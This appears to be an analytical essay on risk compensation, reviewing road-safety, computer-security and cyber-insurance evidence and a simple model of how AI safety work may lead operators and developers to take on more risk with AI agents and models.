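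Suppose the operator instead has a backup that cuts its own losses by the same 80% but does nothing to reduce customers' expected losses of $5 a task. Expanding from 20 tasks to 80 raises customers' expected losses from $100 to $400. The operator gains an extra $1,200, which exceeds the customers' extra $300 in losses, but the customers get none of that gain. If customers lost more than $20 a task, the expansion would do more harm than good overall, and the operator would still profit from it.

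In the economic model in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (Traynor, 2003), safety rules that reduce the typical loss in each accident increase the harm to others, while rules that reduce the number of accidents decrease it. A backup limits losses. A checker prevents accidents, and a command that it blocks can't hurt the operator or anyone else. Elvik expects people to compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that limit injuries. If both are right about AI agents, the safeguards that encourage operators to take the most extra risk may also protect everyone else the most.

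For systems that make mistakes easy to undo, Bhatia and Neuman propose that every reversal should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, even if no damage remains. They compare this to the way aviation records near misses. The score would give a developer a reason to keep its checks strict only if a low score meant losing business.

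## What road safety research found

The best-known claim that people can cancel out a safeguard's whole benefit by taking more risks comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install several safety features. Henderson, writing for Econlib, lists them as seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman concluded that these features had not reduced deaths. Other researchers have since looked for the same effect with seat belts, brakes, racing cars and driver assistance, and most have found that drivers keep much of the benefit.

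### Peltzman's study and its critics

Peltzman could not observe what would have happened without the regulations, so he projected it from how the death rate had moved with economic and other conditions before the rules took effect. He assumed that this relationship would have continued, and compared the projected deaths with the actual ones. Deaths inside cars had fallen, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen enough to offset almost all of that decline. He wrote that the result he could put forward most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a sentence quoted at the head of *Regulation* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute's book on the UCLA school of economics.

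*A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises the theory behind risk compensation. In this theory, drivers value the time that risky driving saves partly because they can use it to earn more money. The theory predicts that when better protection makes a crash less harmful to drivers, they take more risks and hit more pedestrians and cyclists.

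The size of the offset depends heavily on the projection of how many people would have died without the safety features. Suppose engineers expect a set of features to prevent 20% of deaths, and 50,000 people die in a year with the features in place. The table shows the offset under two projections.

| | Lower projection | Higher projection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths projected without the features | 50,000 | 55,000 |
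| Reduction expected if behaviour had not changed | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Actual reduction | 0 | 5,000 |
| Offset | 100% | 55% |

Raising the projection by a tenth turns a complete offset into a partial one, and the accuracy of Peltzman's projection was open to doubt. A reanalysis found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even in the years before regulation. Robertson also judged the conclusions unwarranted, citing data Peltzman had not considered, which showed that the standards reduced deaths.

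Economists who repeated the analysis found smaller offsets. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefit appeared to be much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle Up or Slow Down?*, found an offset large enough to matter but could not estimate it precisely. Across the wider literature, drivers and others usually offset less than half of a safeguard's direct benefit by taking more risk.

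National death rates do not show which drivers changed their behaviour, so Winston and colleagues collected records on 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. After adjusting for careful drivers being more likely to choose these features, the researchers found that neither feature had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

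Their data support that inference only weakly. They had no measurements of speed, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Government engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20%, or about three injuries in a sample of that size, which is too few to detect. There were also over 600 minor collisions. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so drivers who became bolder because of them should have had more. The researchers found no significant increase, which is evidence against risk compensation for airbags. The result is more suggestive of risk compensation for anti-lock brakes, because they are meant to prevent collisions, although some drivers may have used them incorrectly.

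### Seat belts

A new seat belt law changes how well protected many drivers are at once, without changing their cars. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) studied driving in Newfoundland before and after such a law, which raised belt use from 16% of drivers to 77%. They compared it with Nova Scotia, where there was no belt law and belt use stayed the same. They recorded drivers' speed, how closely they followed other cars, whether they stopped at amber lights, and whether they turned left in front of oncoming traffic.

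Driving in Newfoundland changed very little compared with Nova Scotia, except that Newfoundland's drivers became relatively slower on four-lane expressways. Belt use rose enough that a substantial response should have been visible. If the 61% of drivers who had started wearing belts had each driven 5 km/h faster, the average speed would have risen by about 3 km/h.

Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation does not seem to explain deaths and injuries after such laws. One province is a narrow basis for such a general conclusion, but evidence from elsewhere supports it. In England, drivers took sharp bends significantly more slowly eight to nine months after a belt law took effect than they had a year earlier. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared belt laws across the United States, found no significant effect of belt use on how people drove, and concluded that the laws reduced deaths.

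Peltzman's theory also predicts that seat belts endanger people outside the car. In 1981, when Britain was considering a belt law, the geographer John Adams suggested that such laws shifted some injuries from drivers to pedestrians. Britain's law could not settle the question because the country introduced breath tests for drink-driving at the same time. An analysis of American road deaths from 1985 to 2002 provides a better test. States with higher belt use had lower death rates among pedestrians and other people outside cars, even after adjustment for other safety policies and population differences. This is the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Belts can't protect pedestrians, so something else must explain the link, perhaps more careful driving.

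Janssen's 1994 study is the main evidence on the other side. He tested habitual belt wearers and people who usually didn't wear one, and found that people drove faster and less carefully with a belt on. A test-track study that Science Serving Society describes found no systematic change in speed when drivers put belts on or took them off. Even if Janssen is right about individuals, the effect may be too small to show in ordinary traffic, where other cars and speed limits give drivers less freedom to choose their speed.

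Science Serving Society's 1991 chapter put the offset for compulsory seat belts between −20% and 10%. An offset of −20% means that belts make drivers more careful and so prevent a fifth more harm than expected, while 10% means that less careful driving cancels a tenth of the expected benefit. These limits are the author's judgement of the evidence, not a statistical estimate, but he considered a complete offset incompatible with the data.

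### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and usually stops in a shorter distance. Test-track experiments confirmed these advantages, and one researcher predicted from crash records that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10–15%.

In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes and compared their crashes over three years. Drivers with the brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall improvement. They seemed to have reduced their caution on snow and ice more than the brakes justified. German insurers had found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, but riskier drivers might have chosen to buy those cars. The Munich study avoided this problem because the drivers did not choose which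 cars they drove.

The offset in Munich was about 100% when measured by the number of crashes, but smaller when measured by harm, because the additional crashes appeared to be less severe than the ones the brakes had prevented. The experiment can therefore serve as an example of complete or partial compensation, depending on the measure.

Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany found that drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to drive faster, follow more closely and brake later. A 2004 study found that the brakes reduced the risk of crashes between vehicles by 18% but raised the risk of running off the road by 35%. At those rates, total crashes fall only where crashes between vehicles are at least about twice as common as run-off-road crashes.

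The increase in run-off-road crashes could be a side effect of anti-lock brakes rather than a result of bolder driving. A driver who swerves in panic with locked wheels tends to slide straight on, but with anti-lock brakes the car goes where the driver steers it, which may be into a ditch. This would reduce the brakes' benefit even if everyone drove exactly as before. Crash counts alone can't distinguish this effect from bolder driving.

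Results for motorcycles are much better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, reported in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without them. A motorcyclist whose wheel locks is likely to fall, so the brakes prevent a kind of accident that car drivers don't have. Riders who paid extra for the brakes may also have already been more careful. But if the comparison is even roughly right, riders who can feel a safeguard working do not necessarily cancel its benefit by taking more risks.

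### Safeguards that people can feel

A driver with better brakes learns how well they work every time the car stops. The driver can leave a slightly smaller gap to the car ahead, find that the car still stops in time, and leave a smaller one the next day. A seat belt is just as visible, but it does not change how the car handles, and the driver learns nothing about how well it works until there is a crash. Steel beams inside a car's doors are even less likely to change behaviour because most drivers don't know they are there.

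In some experiments, researchers have measured how much of an added safety margin drivers use up. In a 1976 experiment reported by Science Serving Society, people sat in a stationary car and chose the last moment at which they were willing to cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could switch the participants' car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, and they used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset of 74%. Similarly, Swedish drivers with studded winter tyres took a bend faster than drivers with ordinary tyres but were still less likely to skid.

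People can also respond to a visible sign of safety that gives them little protection. An American study counted pedestrian accidents over five years at 400 painted crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people at the painted crossings and 31 at the others. More people used the painted ones, but the accident rate per pedestrian was about twice as high there. The paint seems to have reassured pedestrians without making drivers more careful. The more dangerous crossings may also have been painted first, which would explain part of the difference.

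Risk compensation can also make people more careful when they perceive more danger. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, motor insurance claims fell by 40%, although many people had expected more accidents. Claims returned to normal over the next six weeks. Deaths also fell, and took about two years to return to their earlier level. Drivers apparently took more care while the new arrangement felt dangerous and relaxed as they got used to it.

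### Racing

Racing drivers have much more to gain than commuters from a small added risk, because it may move them up a place in the race. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR's requirement that drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they report that it "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while increasing the number of accidents per race.

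The offset was small for serious injuries to drivers, although Pope and Tollison's result is sometimes cited as proof that safety measures backfire. If a restraint prevents 95% of serious injuries and the number of accidents doubles, serious injuries still fall by 90%. The extra accidents wreck more cars, however, and may hurt people the restraint does not protect.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers compensated completely for safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. This counts against Elvik's view that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that limit injuries. However, racing drivers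 may be unusual because they see crashes often and know how well their cars protect them.

### Driver assistance

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent, so a driver may not notice it for months. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car in front the whole time it is on. Partial automation adds continuous steering but still requires the driver to watch the road.

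Emergency braking works well in real traffic. Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for IIHS, that systems that warn the driver and brake cut rear-end crashes in half, while a warning alone cuts them by 27%. These figures come from crashes on public roads, so they already include the effect of any change in how people drive. Most drivers also leave the system on. It was active in 93% of the cars that researchers checked at dealerships in 2023, compared with 57% for lane departure warnings in cars that could not steer back into the lane.

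Drivers do go faster with the systems that work continuously. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports that many people choose a set speed above the limit. The study followed 40 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks. Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed while using adaptive cruise control* puts the rate of speeding at 95% with adaptive cruise control or partial automation and 77% under manual control. Claims Journal's *Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Crash Risks, U.S. Study Finds* (2021) reports the researchers' calculation that the higher speeds raised the risk of a fatal crash by 10%. That figure covers only speed. Adaptive cruise control also keeps cars further apart, and insurance claims suggest it may lower the risk of crashing.

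Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, found a similar pattern in 24 people who drove about 38,000 miles in Teslas and Cadillacs. With partial automation on, they sped for significantly longer and exceeded the limit by slightly more. In both studies, however, the drivers decided when to turn the system on. If they tended to do so on open roads, where people drive faster anyway, the road would explain some of the difference.

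Averages may also hide large differences between drivers. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched Israel's 2018 speeding tickets with records of 2.6 million cars. It examined three systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane, get too close to the car in front or approach a pedestrian. Its estimates imply that car models with such a system received about 11–14% more speeding tickets. When the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of willingness to break rules, the link appeared only among drivers prone to violations. The main analysis adjusted for distance travelled and type of car but not for engine power, so some of the difference may come from faster cars having more safety equipment.

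Drivers also pay less attention when using partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, some drivers did more things besides driving as they got used to Volvo's system, and others were more distracted from the start. In the other, many Tesla drivers learned how often the car checked that they were paying attention, and some used this to keep doing other things, responding just in time to stop the alerts. These drivers satisfied a safeguard against inattention without paying attention, much as an operator can click through approval prompts without reading them.

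How a system shares control also affects whether drivers step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that people used to systems that switch off when the driver steers are less willing to put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than people whose systems let them steer a little.

None of this shows that partial automation causes more crashes. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police reports from 17 states to compare crash rates per mile for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. She focused on motorways, where drivers mostly use such systems, and on rear-end and lane departure crashes, which the systems might prevent. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane departure crashes than those with ordinary lane departure prevention. Nissans with partial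 automation crashed less often, but they also did so on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have the system on. The most likely explanation is that the people who bought the system were safer drivers or used their cars differently.

Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS held the same view in 2026, when its head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, told Motor1 for *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the data showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Drivers could have offset a real benefit by driving faster and paying less attention. But emergency braking may already have prevented most of the crashes that partial automation would have prevented, and Cicchino could not tell whether a system was on when a car crashed.

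The same difficulty arises with a much larger dataset. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, studied 495,253 crashes in which one car ran into the back of another. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic emergency braking made up an unusually large share of these crashes on wintry surfaces and on curved roads. This could reflect overconfidence like that of the Munich taxi drivers on snow and ice, or drivers could have been as careful as ever while the system worked less well on slippery roads, where any car takes longer to stop. PARTS had no data on driver behaviour and treats the finding as a reason for further research.

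### What carries over to AI operators

Drivers compensate for safeguards by taking more risks, but rarely enough to cancel the whole benefit. They compensate more when they can feel a safeguard working and when they have something to gain, as racing drivers do. Both conditions seem likely to matter for people who run AI agents. An operator who switches from approval prompts to automatic review immediately notices that the agent stops less often, and can use the time saved to give it more work. The operator gets no such signal from a classifier on the developer's servers, just as a driver gets none from a beam inside a car door.

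Operators get much worse feedback than drivers. A driver who brakes too late on a wet road finds out within seconds, but an operator whose checker has missed a dangerous command may not find out for weeks. A correct block can also look like a false alarm. Operators may therefore adjust their behavior to a safeguard's reputation more than to its performance, like the pedestrians who trusted painted crossings.

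Drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a strong reason to keep some of the added safety. An operator usually risks files, money or a job, and sometimes these belong mostly to other people. This suggests that operators may compensate more than drivers do, although road studies do not measure how much more. The extra risk to pedestrians is a closer comparison because it falls on people other than the driver, and the seat belt evidence on that risk is fairly reassuring.

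Drivers are also limited in how much more risk they can take. A driver with better brakes might go 10% faster, but traffic, speed limits and the length of the day prevent anything close to a ninefold increase in exposure. Cancelling auto mode's benefit in Anthropic's experiment would take an increase of roughly that size, and an operator could start nine agents in an afternoon. Small offsets on the road are therefore weak evidence that offsets will be small for agents, unless an administrator's limits on permissions and spending constrain operators as traffic and speed limits constrain drivers.

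Whether people choose the safeguard may also matter. Newfoundland's drivers had to wear seat belts and barely changed how they drove. Programmers who now get auto mode by default are in a similar position, but someone who sets up a sandbox to run a risky task has already decided to take the risk, so results from one group may not apply to the other. If operators resemble Israel's drivers, the response will also vary within each group, and most of the added risk will come from people who were already inclined to ignore the rules.

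## What computer security research found

Computer users resemble AI operators more closely than drivers do, in what they stand to lose and in how little feedback they get. Researchers have looked for risk compensation among people who use antivirus software, privacy settings and insurance against cyberattacks. Some found that protected people take more risk. But most of the studies let people choose their own protection, so the results may reflect existing differences between those who chose it and those who didn't.

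### People with antivirus software

Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, paid people to run a program without telling them what it did. They advertised the job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and raised the payment weekly in steps from one cent to a dollar. The share of people viewing the task who ran the program was 22% at one cent and 43% at a dollar.

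The program was harmless, but it recorded what else was running on the 965 computers that ran it. Malware was present on 17.6% of the 766 computers with security software and on 11.6% of the 199 without it. Christin and colleagues suggest that people with security software take more risks because they trust it to protect them fully. Taken at face value, this would mean that the added risk-taking more than offset the software's protection.

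There are simpler explanations. Some people may have installed security software because their computers were already infected. The researchers also think it likely that some of the programs they counted as security software were malware in disguise. If just 12 of the 135 infected computers in the protected group had only fake security software, moving them to the unprotected group would make the two infection rates about equal. And everyone in the comparison had agreed to run an unknown program, so the figures can't show whether security software made people more willing to do so.

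A more direct hint of risk compensation came from online forums, where workers rated the task as legitimate partly because their antivirus software had not flagged the program. Such software generally relies on lists of known malware, so it could easily have missed something new. These workers treated the absence of a warning as evidence that a risky action was safe, though nobody counted how many reasoned this way.

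For *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (2016), Pearman, Kumar and colleagues monitored more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveyed 114 of them, along with 135 Mechanical Turk workers. In their preliminary results, people with antivirus software were more likely to have turned off Windows updates and to put off updating other software, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even a significant difference could have arisen because people ran out of patience for security chores, as the compliance budget would predict, rather than because they felt safer.

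People with antivirus software were significantly more likely to have had a virus in the past. One participant wrote "I like to poke around on the Internet" and wanted something to clean up the results. Pearman and colleagues read such comments as implying risk compensation, but this participant may have browsed just as freely before installing the software, and installed it for that reason.

Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, tried to deal with this problem statistically, using a larger survey of 1,072 people. Users of paid antivirus products were more likely than others to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after he corrected for people buying the software because of an incident and for the software revealing incidents they would otherwise have missed. It shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use. Jardine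 interprets this as a revised form of risk homeostasis, in which a new safeguard can make people less safe at first and has little or no effect in the long run.

The difference could also shrink if people buy antivirus software after an attack, which is the explanation he tried to rule out. New customers would then have had more incidents in the past year than non-users, and the difference would fade once those attacks were more than a year old. His result therefore supports risk compensation only to the extent that his correction worked. Self-reports add to the uncertainty, because people can't report an infection they never noticed.

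### Experiments with privacy controls

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein ran three experiments with university students for *Misplaced Confidences* (2013). They avoided self-selection by deciding how much control each participant got, and measured risk-taking by how many sensitive questions people answered.

In the first experiment, 132 students filled in a survey, supposedly to create their profiles for a new campus website. Researchers told some students that their profile would definitely appear, and told the rest that half of the profiles, chosen at random, would appear. Random selection halved the chance that anyone would see a student's answers, yet it made students more guarded. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% when publication was certain.

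If we treat the lottery as a safeguard, its offset was about −24%. Had the students behaved the same way in both groups, the lottery would have cut the expected share of intrusive answers made public from 80.8% to 40.4%. But it also made them more careful, and because they answered fewer questions, the share fell to about 31%. Brandimarte and colleagues attribute this to students feeling less in control when chance decided what would be published. A second experiment, with 200 students, replicated the result. In it, letting faculty see the profiles also discouraged disclosure less when publication was certain.

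In the third experiment, the protection also increased people's sense of control. The researchers asked 134 students ten questions about topics such as stealing and drug use. One group knew that the researchers could publish any answer, so students could keep something private only by skipping the question. Another group had a checkbox, and the researchers would publish nothing unless the student ticked it. Every student in that group ticked it, and they disclosed about 25 percentage points more than the first group. With a separate checkbox for each question, the increase was about 36 points.

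If students had answered the same questions as before, the checkbox could only have reduced what became public. Instead, more became public, so by that measure the students more than offset the protection. It is less clear whether they were worse off. The answers were anonymous, and Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for how much people should reveal. The checkbox may also have made the researchers seem more trustworthy. Another group could choose to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them easier to identify. They all agreed, and answered the sensitive questions as freely as those whose details would stay private.

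Brandimarte and colleagues think that control over releasing information distracts people from their lack of control over what others do with it. An operator could make a similar mistake with an agent's permissions. Choosing exactly which folders the agent may read makes the operator feel in control, but it does not determine where the agent sends what it finds there.

### Why direct tests are difficult

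None of these studies tested the full theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people return to a fixed level of risk. In *Risk homeostasis in information security*, Renaud and Warkentin (2017) explain that testing it would require researchers to change the danger people face and watch how they respond, but researchers can't ethically expose participants to real attacks. If the danger is simulated, participants may just be trying to score well. In one experiment that Renaud and Warkentin cite, people disregarded security warnings because the laptop at risk belonged to the researcher.

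The theory also assumes that people can judge their risk accurately, and few computer users can. Someone who clicks on every link may be aiming for a high level of risk or may not know that links can be dangerous. Employees may follow security rules because their employer enforces them or because they want to look responsible. Much security software also runs without users noticing it, so it doesn't meet Hedlund's condition that people must notice a safeguard before they respond to it.

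Renaud and Warkentin suggest comparing two similar organisations, one of which has an email service that is better at catching phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malware). Employees would know how good the filter was, and researchers would count successful attacks. They recognise that two sufficiently similar organisations would be hard to find. The count would also combine the filter's effect with the employees' response to it. A better test might give the filter to randomly chosen employees of one company and measure how often they clicked on harmless imitation phishing messages that the researchers had let through.

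Researchers can also create risk with small amounts of money, as in a 2023 experiment where participants decided how often to check a computer system for intrusions. Each check cost money, as did every moment an intrusion went unnoticed. When security increased, participants monitored the system less well. The effect was significant but only partly offset the benefit of the added security. However, participants chose whether to buy the security, so this experiment did not remove self-selection either.

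Some relaxation is sensible in a task like this. If intrusions happen on average every α seconds, a check costs C₁, and each second of an undetected intrusion costs C₂, the best time between checks is approximately:

√(2αC₁ ÷ C₂)

If better security makes intrusions four times rarer, the best interval between checks doubles. Each intrusion then goes undetected for twice as long on average, so the total undetected time falls by half instead of by three-quarters. The longer interval therefore offsets one-third of the expected reduction, even when the defender monitors the system perfectly.

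### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for some of the losses from an attack. If a firm takes less care because its insurer will pay, that is moral hazard rather than risk compensation, but it is relevant to AI safeguards because both insurance and safeguards can reduce what someone stands to lose from a risky choice. A deployer whose backup can restore deleted files is in much the same position as a firm whose insurer will pay to recover them.

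Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cost $1 million, and a security measure costing $20,000 a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the measure saves the firm an expected $25,000 a year and is worth buying. If an insurer covers 80% of the loss at a fixed premium, the measure saves the firm only $5,000, and the firm has no financial reason to buy it. If the insurer lowers the premium by the $20,000 it expects to save on claims, the measure is worth buying again.

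*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* argues that insured firms will spend more on protecting themselves if insurers can observe their security perfectly and set premiums accordingly. Insurers can also refuse claims that result from a failure to take reasonable precautions. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* uses a different economic model, which predicts that insurance will usually reduce efforts to prevent a breach but increase efforts to limit the damage afterwards.

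Experiments with individuals have found little sign of carelessness. *Developing and Validating a Behavioural Model of Cyberinsurance Adoption* (2021) reports an experiment in which 4,800 people in Germany, Spain, Poland and the UK received virtual coins they could later exchange for euros. Participants chose between basic and advanced security measures, decided whether to buy insurance, and then registered for a conference online. Using a weak password, giving unnecessary personal details, not reading the privacy policy or failing to log out raised their chance of a simulated attack, which could reduce their payment.

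People who bought more security behaved more safely. The researchers present this as evidence against moral hazard, but it bears more directly on risk compensation, because security measures do not shift losses to anyone else. It is weak evidence on either question, since cautious people probably both buy more protection and choose better passwords, which could hide any risk compensation. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* (2025) reports that insured people in an experiment did not behave more riskily either. Many bought more insurance and security than made economic sense, which suggests that they were unusually cautious or misjudged the risk.

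The evidence on firms is mixed. One analysis of how companies prepare for breaches found that some strengthened their defences while others bought insurance and built up cash, and that insurance was replacing investment in defence. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, describes insurance and investment in defence as complementary. Insurers' requirements seem to prompt some investment. FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* summarises a 2025 white paper on healthcare from the University of California, Berkeley, in which 80% of respondents had added controls, staff or audits to qualify for cover or reduce their premiums. This figure doesn't show whether they kept up the same effort once they were insured.

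*MythBusters*, a 2026 study by the insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen, found no evidence that buying cyber insurance increased a firm's risk of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The study used more than a decade of data on Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion. It grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends before any of them bought insurance, then compared the later risk of buyers and non-buyers.

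Marsh concludes that insurance does not increase the risk, but its study could have missed a real increase. Marsh also sells insurance. It assumed that its clients used no other broker, so if some firms it counted as uninsured had bought cover elsewhere, the comparison would understate any difference between insured and uninsured firms. The study didn't measure spending on security, so it doesn't show whether firms spent less on measures they chose themselves while adding those their insurers required.

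With most AI safeguards, no one has the insurer's role. An insurer can inspect a firm's security and raise the premium if it gets worse, but the price of an automatic checker doesn't rise when an operator gives the agent access to a live database. The reassuring results for insurance may therefore depend on supervision that many operators don't have.

### Comparison with the road evidence

The security evidence is weaker than the road evidence. A law in Newfoundland put seat belts on most drivers, and researchers in Munich assigned brakes at random and counted real crashes. None of the antivirus studies assigned the software at random. Christin and colleagues randomised one safeguard, a Windows prompt asking users to approve administrator access. It had no significant effect on how many people ran the program, so the warning did not deter them, but the result does not show whether protection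 makes people bolder. Brandimarte and colleagues controlled who received protection, but they measured disclosure, and any harm from that would have come later, if at all.

The antivirus studies appear to show larger offsets than most road studies, but selection could also explain this if people at high risk were the most likely to buy protection. In the insurance experiments, selection would make the offset look smaller if cautious people bought the most insurance. The size of the offset in either group is therefore weak evidence of how operators will respond to an AI safeguard. The privacy experiments give better evidence that people respond to how much control they feel they have, even when their actual risk rises as they feel more in control.

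Attackers make the offset harder to measure because they adapt. Criminals can test new malware against popular security software and change it until it gets through, whereas an icy road stays the same when cars get better brakes. Suppose ten attacks arrive each month and a filter blocks 80% of them. If attackers respond by sending 20, four get through instead of the expected two. The offset formula then gives 25%, the same as if users had doubled their own exposure, even though the users have changed nothing.

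Attackers' choice of targets can also hide risk compensation. If attackers give up on people with the filter and turn to people without it, protected users may have fewer infections even while clicking on more dangerous links. Comparing the two groups would then overstate the filter's overall benefit, because part of the difference would come from attacks that moved to unprotected users. Insurance might instead attract criminals who expect a larger ransom. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) points out that researchers have studied moral hazard much more than they have studied how insurance and victims' behaviour influence criminals.

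How much this matters for AI agents depends on whether an attacker is involved. When an agent misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder, there is no attacker, so researchers can attribute a change in such accidents to the agent, the checker or the operator. With prompt injection, they would also need to record how many attacks were attempted and whether the attackers had changed their methods.

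## When safer models lead developers to deploy more dangerous ones

Developers can offset a safety gain by releasing a more capable model than they would otherwise have risked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce the kind they prefer. The economist Philip Trammell suggests that this method made models more reliable and so may have made some companies comfortable releasing more powerful ones. He devised a simple mathematical model to find out when releasing more powerful models cancels the benefit of safety work, but he takes no position on how large the effect is for AI.

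### One developer's choice

In Trammell's model, people outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe that nobody survives or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is:

e^(−C/S)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the developer releases nothing, C is 0 and survival is certain. The probability of survival falls with more capability and rises with more safety work.

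The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k. The constant k is how much better the people at the company consider life without the AI than a catastrophe. It has the same units as C, so if k is 1, surviving without the AI is worth as much to them as one unit of capability. Their expected payoff is:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small addition to C raises the value of surviving in proportion to 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving in proportion to 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best choice is therefore:

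C = S − k

If S is less than k, even a little capability is too dangerous, and the developer releases nothing.

With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is about 61%. Researchers then double the safety work to S = 4. The chance of survival would rise to 78% if the developer kept C = 1, but the developer now prefers C = 3, so it falls to 47%. The chance of catastrophe therefore rises from 39% to 53% instead of falling to 22%, an offset of about 178%.

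Doubling safety work leads the developer to triple capability, C, because k is fixed at 1. The extra safety work halves the proportional risk of adding capability, so the developer doubles C + k from 2 to 4, which raises C from 1 to 3. If k were 0, meaning the developer thought life without AI was no better than a catastrophe, C would double and survival would stay at about 37% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would improve survival only if k were negative, meaning the developer preferred a catastrophe to life without AI.

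The developer is acting rationally, since its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 when S doubles. For the developer, the extra capability outweighs the extra risk, but people who gain nothing from the capability are simply less likely to survive.

Safety work lets a developer gain capability with less risk to survival, which Trammell compares to a fall in price. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper may buy so many more of them that they end up with fewer potatoes. Similarly, a developer may add so much capability that survival becomes less likely than it was before the safety work.

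One critic objected that the formula gives every AI some chance of causing a catastrophe, although many uses are plainly harmless. Trammell replied that C = 0 can represent the most capable system that still carries no risk. The result also doesn't depend on this exact formula. If the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S, small increases in C above the safe level add very little risk, but doubling S from 2 to 4 with k = 1 still lowers the chance of survival from about 85% to 81%.

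### A limit on useful capability

The developer in this model always wants more capability if it can have it safely. Trammell considers that unrealistic, since at any given time there is a point beyond which more capability or wider deployment would cost more than it brought in. The table shows what happens if that point is C = 3, with k still at 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
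|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, more safety work (S) lowers survival until the developer reaches the most capability it could want. After that, the developer no longer responds by adding capability, so further safety work raises survival. Survival is lowest at S = 4 and doesn't return to its S = 2 level of 61% until S = 6.

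Aviation probably followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than today. Planes became safe enough for mass travel, which made crashes more common, and later safety work made each flight much less dangerous.

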